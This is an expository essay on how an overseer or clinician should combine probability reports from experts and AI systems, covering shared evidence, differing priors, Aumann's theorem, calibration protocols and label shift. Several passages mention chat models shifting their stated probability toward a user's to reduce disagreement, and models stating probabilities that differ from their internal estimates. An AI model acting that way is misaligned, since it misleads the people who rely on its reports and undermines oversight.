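Adding the evidence from two reports counts some of it twice if the reports share evidence. In Weatherson's second game, the organiser replaces only some of the nine unmarked marbles before showing the jar to the second inspector. The listener knows how many marbles were replaced, but not which ones. The exact formula for the answer is now long and messy. Weatherson calculated the answer for each combination of reports and found that it moves away from 50% in nearly equal steps as the organiser replaces more marbles.

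That suggests an approximation. Let *k* be the share of the evidence that is independent. For a prior of 50%,

$$P(\text{new})\approx(1-k)\,G+k\,M$$

where *G* is the geometric pool of the two reports and *M* is the result of multiplying their odds. With two reports of 70%, *G* is 70% and *M* is 84%. If a third of the evidence is independent, the listener should end at about 75%. Weatherson's estimates track the exact values closely, but he calls the simplifications "dire". The listener has to know *k*, and each added expert roughly doubles the number of quantities needed to describe who shares what with whom.

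His third game gives one inspector a jar of 20 marbles. The organiser then removes ten of the unmarked ones and shows the rest to the other inspector. The listener hears both reports, rounded to the nearest 10%, but isn't told who saw the larger jar. The best response is roughly to adopt whichever report is further from the prior of 50%, because that inspector probably has stronger evidence and the other has probably seen less. Reports of 50% and 80% lead to 79.8%, and reports of 30% and 60% lead to about 35%. An overseer comparing two AI systems could use the same reasoning if one had read everything the other had and both weighed evidence properly, since the rule would otherwise favour an overconfident system.

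A second opinion can be useful even when both parties have seen exactly the same evidence, because they may make different mistakes in reading it. Easwaran and colleagues consider two meteorologists with the same data. Each knows that the data support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, and each is 75% sure that it is 60%, so both report 55%. Their agreement makes it 90% likely that 60% is the right reading, so they should both move to 58%.

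Conditional independence can also fail because of what the evidence is about. In another of the paper's examples, two people draw a coin that is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Each has separate evidence about which kind it is, and both give heads 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which can't be right for a coin whose chance of heads is at most 67%. Their evidence bears on the type of coin, so they should multiply their odds for the type and then use the result to work out the chance of heads, which is about 62%. (The paper prints 63%, apparently a slip.) The same problem can arise with late deliveries. If the overseer and the system each have evidence only about how reliable the supplier generally is, no amount of agreement should raise their probability of a late delivery above the lateness rate of the worst supplier they consider possible.

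### When the system started somewhere else

Everyone in the marble games starts from the same prior. An overseer and an AI system often won't, and where a common prior might come from is a question for the next case. But the overseer doesn't need to share the system's prior to divide it out. With conditionally independent evidence,

$$\text{overseer's new odds}=\text{overseer's odds}\times\frac{\text{reported odds}}{\text{system's prior odds}}$$

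This solves the problem of the late delivery, in which the overseer is at 20% and the system reports 60%. Everything depends on where the system started:

| System's prior | Likelihood ratio of its evidence | Overseer's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 | 88% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 6 | 60% |
| 36% | 2.7 | 40% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 60% | 1 | 20% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 11% |

If the system started at 10% and rose to 60%, it must have found strong evidence of a delay, and the overseer should end up more confident of a delay than the system is. If it started at 75% and fell to 60%, it found evidence that the delivery will be on time. The overseer should then lower their own estimate of a delay, even though the system's 60% is three times as high.

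The overseer should defer to the system if it started at 20%, the overseer's own probability. Easwaran and colleagues describe a case where this could happen, in which two people pool what they know and agree on a probability, then one goes off to collect more evidence while the other stays at home. When the first returns with a new number, the other should adopt it.

Averaging gives 40%, which is right only if the system's prior was 36%. Geometric pooling gives 38%, which is right only if the prior was 38%. Nobody would choose either formula because they believed the system had the prior it requires.

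The table assumes that the two parties saw different evidence. Suppose they both started at 10% and both read about the strike at the port, which has a likelihood ratio of 3 and takes each to 25%. The overseer then learns something mildly reassuring and drops to 20%, while the system finds separate evidence of trouble and rises to 60%. The right divisor is 25%, the system's probability after the shared news, and it takes the overseer to 53%. Dividing by the original 10% would give 77%, because it counts the strike twice.

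So the number to divide out is the probability the system would state if it had only the evidence it shares with the overseer. Weatherson doubts that ordinary people can identify what experts have in common, since ordinary people lack the experts' shared training. An overseer who runs an AI system is better placed, because they can give a fresh copy of the system their own file on the supplier, ask for a probability, and then ask again with the system's additional material included. Dividing the second odds by the first measures what the additional material contributed. When the shared evidence is a market price, as it often is for AI forecasters, this correction can remove most of what looked like new information in the report.

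The ratio reflects the strength of the evidence only if the system updates correctly. Filbry, Melo and Gal found that language models generally violate Bayes' theorem when they update in conversation. Suppose a system overreacts, so that its odds move by the square of the true likelihood ratio. If it started at 10% and reports 60%, its odds rose by a factor of 13.5, but the true likelihood ratio was only about 3.7. An overseer who started at 20% should then move to 48%, not 77%.

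Easwaran and colleagues make this kind of correction with exponents. An exponent below 1 weakens a source's evidence, and one above 1 strengthens it. With an exponent of 2, a listener at 50% who hears 80% moves to 94%. They find an exponent above 1 curious, because it means the listener thinks the source's evidence deserves more confidence than the source itself has. This is less strange when the source is an AI system whose developer has trained it to hedge.

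### Two possible priors

An overseer may be able to narrow the system's prior to a few candidates without knowing which is right. Suppose the company uses two systems for delivery forecasts, and the overseer thinks the 60% is equally likely to have come from either. One has a prior of 20% and reports 60% after seeing a signal that has a probability of 0.6 if the delivery will be late and 0.1 if it will be on time. The other has a prior of 75% and reports 60% after seeing a signal that has a probability of 0.4 if the delivery will be late and 0.8 if it will be on time.

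If the overseer knew that the report came from the first system, they would move to 60%. If they knew it came from the second, they would move to 11%. It is tempting to average these answers and settle on 36%. Counting cases shows why that is wrong. Take 1,000 deliveries that the overseer considers 20% likely to be late, and give half of them to each system:

| | Late deliveries with a report of 60% | Punctual deliveries with a report of 60% |
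|---|---|---|
| System with a prior of 20% | 60 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| System with a prior of 75% | 40 of 100 | 320 of 400 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 360 of 800 |

Of the 460 deliveries with a report of 60%, 100 are late, which is about 22%. The overseer should barely move from 20%.

The average of 36% gives the two systems equal weight, but they stopped being equally likely when the report arrived. The overseer expects most deliveries to be on time, and the second system reports 60% for most punctual deliveries. The second system produced 360 of the 460 reports, so the overseer should now be 78% confident that the report came from it. Weighting the two answers by 22% and 78% gives the correct result. Averaging the priors instead of the answers gives a prior of 47.5% and a posterior of 29%, which is also wrong.

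Weatherson notes that the same mistake can arise when evidence is partly shared. A listener who is unsure how much two experts share can't apply his formula for each possible *k* and then weight the results by how likely each *k* seemed before the reports. The reports change those probabilities and sometimes rule out a value of *k*. For example, if two inspectors report 20% and 80%, they can't have shared nearly all their marbles.

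An overseer who is uncertain about the prior needs to know the size of the signal's two probabilities as well as their ratio, which was enough when the prior was known. If the second system's signal were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.08, its likelihood ratio would still be 0.5, but most reports of 60% would come from the first system, and the correct answer would be 47%. So even an overseer who knows both candidate priors, and knows that they are equally likely, can't calculate the answer without knowing how often each system says 60%. It would be easier to find out which system is speaking, which would move the overseer's estimate from 22% to either 60% or 11%.

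### A die with a million sides

Sometimes everyone knows the prior. Someone rolls a fair million-sided die, looks at it, and says they are 99.9% sure it landed on 749,763. How confident should a listener be?

The question came up in an online forum, in reply to someone who proposed treating an AI as a truth detector that is wrong one time in 1,000. On that view, a statement made with 99.9% confidence multiplies the listener's odds by about 1,000. The listener, who started at one in a million, would end at about one in 1,000 and so would almost completely disbelieve a person who had just looked at the die.

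Dividing the speaker's reported odds by the speaker's prior odds gives the likelihood ratio of the speaker's evidence. The speaker also started at one in a million and ended at 99.9%, so the ratio is about a billion. A listener with the same prior multiplies their prior odds by a billion and ends at 99.9% too. The proposal mistakenly used the reported odds as the likelihood ratio, which would be correct only if the speaker had started at 50%.

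Counting errors also explains the billion. If a detector answers yes or no about one number fixed in advance and is wrong one time in 1,000, it gives about 1,000 false alarms per million rolls. The person with the die can name any face, so if they are wrong once in 1,000 rolls and their errors are spread evenly, they will wrongly name 749,763 only about once in a billion rolls. The forum commenter accepted this and withdrew the first answer.

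Easwaran and colleagues give a smaller example of this problem. You have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is April 8 or April 9, with a 50% chance of each. If you consider only whether it is April 8 and use their basic rule, her 50% counts as no evidence and you stay at 1 in 365. They fix this by applying the rule to all 365 days at once, which takes you to 50%. You get the same answer by dividing her odds by the odds of her prior, 1 in 365.

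Deferring to the person with the die is only nearly right, because it assumes that errors are spread evenly across the numbers. Suppose that once in 10,000 rolls the speaker ignores the die and says 777,777 as a joke. The die lands on that number once in a million rolls, so the joke is about 100 times more common than a real 777,777. A listener who hears 749,763 can still be 99.9% confident that the die landed on it, but one who hears 777,777 should be only about 1% confident.

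## A person and a machine that exchange probabilities

In the marble games, each inspector gives a single report. An overseer who uses a chat model can reply to its report with their own 20%, see the model's revised number, revise theirs, and continue for as long as they like. Under certain conditions, two parties who do this correctly must end up agreeing.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have a common prior, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A common prior means the two would hold the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Their evidence can be completely different, and neither has to reveal any of it.

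### Common knowledge and the proof

A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* explains this with two children who both have muddy foreheads. Each sees the other's mud and so knows that at least one forehead is muddy. A teacher announces this and asks whether they know if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each can now reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and known the answer, so when the teacher asks again, both know that their own forehead is muddy.

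For the proof, imagine a list of all possible states of the world. Each person's information sorts the list into groups. They know which group contains the actual state, but they can't tell the states within a group apart. Let *C* be the set of states that common knowledge leaves open. It consists of whole groups belonging to the first person, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. Since the first person's posterior *q* is common knowledge, it must be *q* in every one of these groups. Therefore

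$$P(H\mid C)=\frac{\sum_j P(H\cap C_j)}{\sum_j P(C_j)}=\frac{\sum_j q\,P(C_j)}{\sum_j P(C_j)}=q$$

The second person's groups divide *C* differently, but the same calculation shows that their posterior is also *P*(*H* | *C*). The proof needs the common prior because both calculations must use the same *P*. If each person had their own prior, their probabilities for *H* given *C* could differ.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where the claim is true in states 1 and 4 and the actual state is 1. The first person can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and the second can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}. The first person's probability is therefore 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. This doesn't force them to agree, because the second person thinks the state might be 3, in which case the first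 wouldn't know the second's probability. They reach agreement if they say their probabilities aloud. When the second person says 1/3, that publicly rules out state 4. The first person would now be at zero if the state were 3, so when they say 1/2, the second person rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

### Nine states and four announcements

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis turned this into a general procedure in 1982. Two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their current probability, and each updates on the other's announcements. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their result that such an exchange always settles in agreement if there are finitely many states.

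Suppose there are nine equally likely states, the claim is true in states 3 and 4, and the actual state is 1. The first party knows only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the actual state. The second knows only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each knows what the other's groups are.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States left open |
|---|---|---|
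| First party: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Second party: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| First party: 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Second party: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

The first party's group is {1, 2, 3}, and the claim is true in one of those states, so they announce 1/3. They would also have announced 1/3 for {4, 5, 6}, but zero for {7, 8, 9}, so the announcement rules out states 7, 8 and 9.

The second party's group is {1, 2, 3, 4}, where the claim is true in two of the four states, so they announce 1/2. In state 5 or 6 they would have announced zero. The first party already knew that the state was 1, 2 or 3, so they learn nothing new about the claim and repeat 1/3. If the state had been 4, they would have become certain of the claim. The repeated 1/3 therefore rules out state 4, and the second party lowers their probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

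The second party therefore updates because the first party's probability stayed the same. A chat model that drifted towards the user's number would undermine this inference. If it answered the user's 1/2 with 40% just to reduce the disagreement, the user could no longer tell what evidence the model had.

The inference also depends on knowing the other side's groups, which are part of the information structure. Aumann argues that assuming this loses no generality, because a full description of each state can include how each person receives information. But then the common prior must also cover how each person receives information. An overseer and an AI system would need the same probabilities for late deliveries and for which documents the system would retrieve in each case.

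In Aumann's example, two people consider every bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads announces a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, and the one who sees tails announces 1/3. Each can infer the other's toss, so both move to 1/2. Now suppose each sees four tosses without knowing how many the other saw. One sees three heads and the other sees one. They again announce 2/3 and 1/3, but neither can tell whether the other's number comes from one toss or several. They can still reach agreement through further announcements if they share a prior for the number of tosses each person gets.

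### How long agreement takes

Aaronson originally suspected that honest people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved otherwise. For two parties with a common prior to come within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a sufficient number of messages is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

For agreement within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, this comes to 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor. The bound is the same whether the parties know ten facts each or ten million. It also holds if they send two-bit summaries instead of exact probabilities. In some cases, repeatedly announcing one's probability takes nearly 1/*ε*² bits, though another protocol can sometimes use fewer.

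The calculations are much harder than the conversation. Aaronson showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could tell the difference, but his method takes time exponential in 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶), and he considers it impractical.

He also points out that such an exchange would be unlike ordinary conversation. Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies with 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to move only to 15% out of deference to a friend.

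A chat model that jumps from 5% to 90% after hearing the user's opinion might be updating correctly on what the user knows, or just shifting towards the user's view. An observer can't tell which from the sequence of numbers alone. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that any finite sequence of alternating probabilities could be the start of a rational exchange, as long as each party immediately agrees when the other announces 0% or 100%. In one of their examples, the parties agree on 1/4 for four announcements in a row and then both move to 3/4. The proof relies on choosing states and information to fit the numbers, so an overseer who knows what the model read can rule out many of these explanations.

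### Agreement on the wrong number

Even perfect Bayesians can agree without learning what they jointly know. *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum post about the 1982 paper, describes two people who each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the results match. Each gives a match a probability of 1/6 both before and after rolling, and this is common knowledge, so they already agree. If both rolled a six, telling each other their results would raise that probability to 100%.

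Such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that each face has a different frequency and a six comes up 17.0% of the time, a person who rolled a six will reveal the roll by announcing 17.0%. In practice, an AI system that rounds to the nearest 5% would hide the roll again. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage that Econlib reprints, call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". That is true for the purpose of reaching agreement, but a summary can leave out the detail that would settle the question. An overseer who can ask a chat model for its evidence should ask for that as well as a number.

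The post also describes two people who agree but should still update. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time, and someone tosses it twice. Each person sees one toss, chosen at random, and doesn't know which one the other saw. Both see heads, so each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When one of them announces this, the other should move to about 94%, because the announcer may have seen the other toss.

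Agreement does not guarantee that the agreed probability is accurate. Aaronson studies only how long the parties take to agree, and notes that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging a message. A common prior can also be wrong. Suppose 40% of deliveries have lately been late, but the overseer and the system both start from an outdated 5%. If the evidence for a late delivery has a likelihood ratio of 6, they will agree on 24%, when the right answer is 80%.

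### Where a common prior would come from

Aumann took the assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He didn't think these disagreements were conclusive evidence, because the people involved may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

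Stephen Morris, an economist with no connection to the Morris rule for densities, objected in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995) that rationality doesn't require people to share a prior. The standard theory requires each person's probabilities to be coherent, but it doesn't specify which prior to start from. People with different priors can come to agree as they learn, but only on questions with enough evidence.

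In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Faruk Gul objected that the parties may never have held these priors. People have only their current beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the theorist adds an earlier stage to describe them. It is then hard to see why the two parties' probabilities should be equal at this imaginary stage. Aumann published a reply the same year.

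The economist Robin Hanson asks instead how priors could come to differ. Aaronson summarises an argument that Hanson made with Tyler Cowen. If you and I have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps our friends or teachers. We can go back to before that influence, when our priors were the same, and treat the influence as evidence we have received since. Eventually only our genes are left to explain the difference, and it is awkward to be confident in an opinion that you would have reversed with different genes. Hanson made this more precise in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), where he argues that people who keep different priors must disagree about where those priors came from, each believing that their own came from the process that tracked the facts.

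This argument gives people with different priors something to investigate, and the investigation is unusually practical for an AI system. It doesn't refute Morris, since someone can coherently believe that their own upbringing tracked the facts better.

For a trained model, the regress ends at a network with random weights, which has no sensible probability for a late delivery. It is more useful to define the prior as before, as the probability the system would state without the case-specific evidence. A common prior then means that the overseer and the system would give the same probabilities if they had the same file. Training on human writing makes this more plausible, because the model has learned much of the background knowledge that people use. Later training and the deployer's instructions make it less plausible, because both can change the stated probability without adding any information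 about deliveries. If the stated probability also varies with the wording of the question, Gul's objection is even stronger, because there is no single prior to compare.

An overseer can test part of the assumption by giving a fresh copy of the system the same file they have and checking whether it states the same probability. If the copy states 35% and the overseer's probability is 20%, Hanson's question is what caused the difference. The overseer should move towards 35% if the difference arose because the system's training covered thousands of similar suppliers, but has no reason to move if it arose because the deployer told the system to err on the side of caution. Even a match on this claim would be far from enough for Aumann's theorem, which requires a match across every state.

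### Calibration instead of a common prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with conditions that the parties can check against outcomes. Its example is a doctor who works with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

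The protocol runs over many days, with one case per day:

1. The model states a prediction based on its data.
2. The doctor replies with their own prediction, which can take the model's into account.
3. They alternate until two successive predictions are within *ε* of each other.
4. Both see the outcome, and the next day begins.

The condition is "conversation calibration". For the model, it means that on the days when the doctor has just said *w* and the model replies *v*, the outcome occurs a share *v* of the time. In symbols, for every round *k* in which the model speaks and every pair of values *v* and *w*,

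$$\sum_t \mathbb{1}[p_m^{t,k}=v]\;\mathbb{1}[p_h^{t,k-1}=w]\;(p_m^{t,k}-y^t)=0$$

Here *p*ₘ is the model's prediction, *p*ₕ is the doctor's, *y* is the outcome, and the sum covers the days *t* on which the conversation reached round *k*. The doctor has to meet the same condition when replying to the model. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be calibrated given the whole conversation so far, but conversation calibration conditions on only the latest two numbers, which makes it much easier to achieve and check.

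To see why this leads to agreement, let *p* be one party's prediction and *q* the other's reply. If the replies are calibrated in this way, then on average

$$(p-y)^2=(p-q)^2+(q-y)^2$$

For example, suppose the overseer said 20% and the system replied 60% for 100 deliveries, and 60 of them were late. The overseer's average squared error is 0.40 and the system's is 0.24. The difference is 0.16, the square of the 40-point gap. Every reply that differs from the previous probability by more than *ε* therefore lowers the average squared error by more than *ε*². If more than a share *δ* of conversations are still going, the average squared error over all days falls by at least *δε*² per round. This average is always between 0 and 1, so after 1/(*δε*²) rounds at least 1 − *δ* of the conversations must have ended in agreement.

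This is the same bound as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require a common prior. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first prediction, and longer conversations bring larger improvements. Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that approximately meets the condition, whoever it talks to.

The theorem requires both parties to be calibrated, but nobody can convert the doctor to make them so. An overseer who sticks to 20% every time the system says 60% fails the condition if more than 20% of those deliveries are late. The overseer can find this out from the record. As with an ordinary track record, they don't need to know the system's prior, because outcomes replace the common prior used in Aumann's proof.

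Checking requires many outcomes because each round has 121 possible pairs of numbers, even if both parties round to the nearest 10%. Collina and colleagues offer a less demanding version in which the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. With three possible treatments, there are only nine pairs to check. The parties stop when each considers the other's recommendation within *ε* of the best in expected benefit, and the bound falls to 1/(*δε*) rounds. With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000. These are worst-case figures, but even 100 rounds is a lot for one patient.

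The guarantee also covers most days but doesn't apply to any particular day. To apply it to a single conversation, Collina and colleagues go back to assuming two Bayesians with a shared and correct prior. So the weaker conditions don't help an overseer who has one unusual question and no history of similar ones.

Conversation calibration doesn't ensure that the parties combine what they know, either. The two people with fair dice satisfy it by always saying 1/6. A follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), aims to have the parties combine their information as well as agree. It requires a stronger condition, "conversation swap regret", which implies conversation calibration, and it continues each conversation for a fixed number of rounds even if the parties agree sooner. But no exchange of honest probabilities would combine the information in the dice example, because neither person's number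 ever varies.

### The cost of agreement when priors differ

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the Bayesian parties and drops the common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers *N* agents, some human and some AI, who have to agree on *M* tasks. For each task there is a quantity whose expected value depends on which of *D* states the world is in. All pairs of agents must come within *ε* of each other on every task, with high probability. The main lower bound on the information they must exchange is

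$$\Omega\!\left(M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)\right)\ \text{bits}$$

The Ω means "at least this much, up to a constant factor". Going from two agents and one task to ten agents and 100 tasks multiplies the bound by 2,500. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI systems with all human values at once is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives.

The bound describes the worst case. For some tasks and priors, no protocol can do better, however rational or computationally powerful the agents are, but other cases may be far easier. The bound also has little to do with differing priors. The proof in the first version, Nayebi (2025), uses agents who share a uniform prior, so the bound comes from the number of tasks and pairs of agents.

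Differing priors appear in a stronger bound. Nayebi measures the distance *ν* between two priors by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a single yes-or-no claim, priors of 20% and 60% are 0.8 apart. For one class of protocols, the agents must exchange at least

$$\Omega\!\left(M N^2\,[\,D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\,]\right)\ \text{bits}$$

The number of states doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so twenty facts produce about a million states. With priors 0.8 apart, *Dν* is then about 840,000, while log(1/*ε*) for agreement within five points is about 4. In a June 2026 talk at a meeting for the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, Nayebi presented this as a barrier even for "well-behaved" Bayesian communication.

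The assumptions are fairly specific, however. Each bit of a message can change the relative probability of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents' information has to overlap in a particular pattern. Most importantly, the agents must establish a common prior before they try to agree. In Nayebi's own algorithm, the agents likewise exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior, adopt it, and then follow Aaronson's procedure, which takes at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*ε*²*δ*²) messages. Nayebi also assumes, as Aumann did, that everyone knows how everyone else's information is grouped.

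Collina and colleagues avoid the term in *D* because their parties never reconcile their priors. The parties instead see outcomes every day and use them to correct their predictions, whereas Nayebi's agents get no such feedback.

For two agents with limited computing power who already share a prior and need to agree only within 50 points half the time, Nayebi's bound on the number of calculations is about 10 to the power of 10¹³, far more than any computer could perform. But this is an upper bound for one method of imitating perfect Bayesians, and people and chat models can have useful conversations without meeting that standard.

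Readers have also asked whether training has already supplied many of the required bits. In the discussion of *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's summary of this work and a related paper on AI systems that accept correction, one side argues that pretraining doesn't evade the bound, because the bits have to come from somewhere. The other side replies that 30 trillion words or word fragments of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. Both points seem right. The bound applies regardless of who supplies the bits, but an overseer who starts with a model trained on human text doesn't have to supply most of them in conversation.

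An overseer with a single claim to assess may not need to agree with the system. As calculated earlier, an overseer at 20% should move to 77% when a system that started at 10% reports 60%. If the overseer had no evidence of their own, both are now using the same evidence, and the remaining 17-point gap comes entirely from their different priors. Closing it would require one of them to give up their prior, and more messages about the delivery wouldn't show which of them should.

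## A clinician with an AI risk score and no base rate

Some hospital software gives each patient a risk score, the probability that they have a particular condition. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have the condition and the scores are calibrated there. A clinician at a community practice, where one patient in twenty has the condition, runs the same software and gets a score of 60%. If the evidence for the condition is equally strong in both places, the clinician should read that score as about 7%.

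Suppose the AI gives a score of 60% to 12% of patients with the condition and 8% of patients without it. Out of 1,000 hospital patients, 60 of the 500 who have the condition get that score, and so do 40 of the 500 who don't. Out of 1,000 patients at the practice, 6 of the 50 who have it get that score, and so do 76 of the 950 who don't. So only 6 of the 82 patients with that score at the practice have the condition.

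Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. With *s* for the score, *b* for the old base rate and *b*′ for the new one,

$$P(\text{condition})=\frac{s\,\dfrac{b'}{b}}{s\,\dfrac{b'}{b}+(1-s)\,\dfrac{1-b'}{1-b}}$$

The adjustment divides the model's stated odds by the old prior odds and multiplies the result by the new ones. One example is a model trained on a case-control study in which researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Such a model has a prior of 50% in every clinic that uses it, and the developer could tell clinicians this.

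The correction works only if patients with the condition have the same mix of measurements in both places, and so do patients without it. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, call a change that affects only the base rate "label shift". Saerens and colleagues point out that this assumption requires choosing the training cases by diagnosis alone, not by the measurements the model uses.

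Hospital patients differ from the practice's patients in more than how many have the condition. If doctors refer people because of an abnormal blood test, the hospital's healthy patients will have unusually alarming results. Suppose only 2% of healthy patients at the practice score 60%, instead of 8%. The likelihood ratio of that score is then 6 instead of 1.5, and a patient who scores 60% has a 24% chance of having the condition. The practice may also see the condition at an earlier stage. If only 6% of patients who have it score 60%, and the rate for healthy patients is still 8%, the score is weak evidence against the condition and the chance is 4%. The formula gives 7% in all these cases, and the clinician needs outcomes from some of the practice's own patients to find out which case applies.

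### When the new base rate is unknown

Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the new base rate from the scores alone:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct every new patient's score to the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected scores and use the result as the next estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

For example, suppose software with a prior of 50% gives every patient a score of either 80% or 20%. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, 26% of patients will score 80%, and the average score will be 36%. Correcting the scores to a base rate of 36% and averaging again gives 27%. The next round gives 22%, and the estimate eventually settles at 10%, the only base rate at which the software would give 26% of patients the higher score.

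They tested the method with a neural network trained on artificial data in which two classes were equally common. When one class made up only 10% of the new cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7% on average. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. But the method needs scores calibrated for the old population, and Alexandari and colleagues note that modern neural networks often don't provide them.

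### Estimating a prior from average reports

A clinician may instead know the local base rate but not the software's prior. If a source updates by Bayes' theorem, the average of its reports over many cases equals its prior. With *E* for the possible evidence,

$$\sum_E P(E)\,P(H\mid E)=P(H)$$

Genest and Schervish required the overseer's own posteriors to average to the overseer's prior, and here the same requirement applies to the source. In the marble game with an urn that is 80% white, an inspector's reports vary from jar to jar but average 80%.

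Suppose a vendor runs its software on 1,000 typical patients from its own records and the scores average 30%. The vendor can calculate this average without knowing which patients had the condition. If the average is the software's prior, a score of 60% has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and a clinician whose local base rate is 5% should update to 16%.

The patients have to come from the population that the prior describes. The software in the earlier example had a prior of 50%, but its scores averaged 36% in a clinic where 10% of patients had the condition, so the average matched neither number. The average must also include every score, because if the software displays only high scores, the clinician will overestimate its prior.

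A real system may not update by Bayes' theorem. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) studies models that assign probabilities to a list of options without being trained on the particular task. It calls a model's average reported probability its "implicit prior", and notes that this equals the base rate if the model is calibrated. But a matching average doesn't show that a model is calibrated, since the model can still give the wrong probability in every case.

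The method can be accurate on one task and far off on another. In one test, 30.9% of the texts were hate speech, but three models gave that category an average probability of 44% to 58%. On a set of questions sorted into six types, one of the same models had an average within 5.2 percentage points of the true share for every type.

Iqbal and colleagues then changed the mix of categories and used the implicit prior to correct the reports. On hate speech, the correction lowered one model's calibration error only from 0.271 to 0.254, whereas a method that also used labelled examples lowered it to 0.071. On the two tasks where the implicit priors were furthest off, correcting from the true base rate of the original data left every such model worse calibrated than no correction. I think this is the most useful result here for an overseer. The prior to divide out is the one built into the reports,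 even if it describes the population poorly.

Reasoning before answering can also make a language model's prior harder to infer. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the positions that models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning. A Bayesian's starting position shouldn't predict the direction of the change, but the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This happened on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. If a model starts at 30% and its reasoning lowers that to 20% on average, averaging its reports won't recover the starting point.

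There is some evidence in the other direction. Imran and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more coherently. But an overseer usually sees only a model's stated probabilities. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in the early rounds of repeated games, models' stated probabilities followed Bayes' theorem less closely than their internal estimates did.

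### Two reports and one patient

In an emergency department, a clinician may have a risk score, a specialist's judgment and no past reports from either. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, use this example to introduce a problem with very little information:

1. The patient belongs to a low-risk or a high-risk group. The clinician doesn't know the risk in either group or the share of patients in each.
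2. Each source sees a private signal that depends on the patient's group. It then reports the correct Bayesian probability of an adverse event.
3. The clinician sees only the two reports and has to combine them into one probability.
4. The event happens or it doesn't, and the clinician's loss is the squared error.

The groups are the model's hidden "states." As with Easwaran and colleagues' coins, the signals are evidence about the group and only indirectly about the outcome.

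Robust aggregation looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss relative to someone who knows everything. That person knows the groups, the priors and both signals, and gives the correct probability *b*. The regret of a rule *f* is

$$\text{regret}(f)=\max\;E\left[(f(x_1,x_2)-b)^2\right]$$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two reports and the maximum covers every situation that the clinician can't rule out. A regret of 0.0255 means that even in the worst situation, the typical gap between the clinician's answer and the correct one is about 16 percentage points.

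Chen and colleagues propose multiplying the two reported odds and raising the product to a power:

$$\frac{f}{1-f}=\left(\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}\times\frac{x_2}{1-x_2}\right)^{0.585}$$

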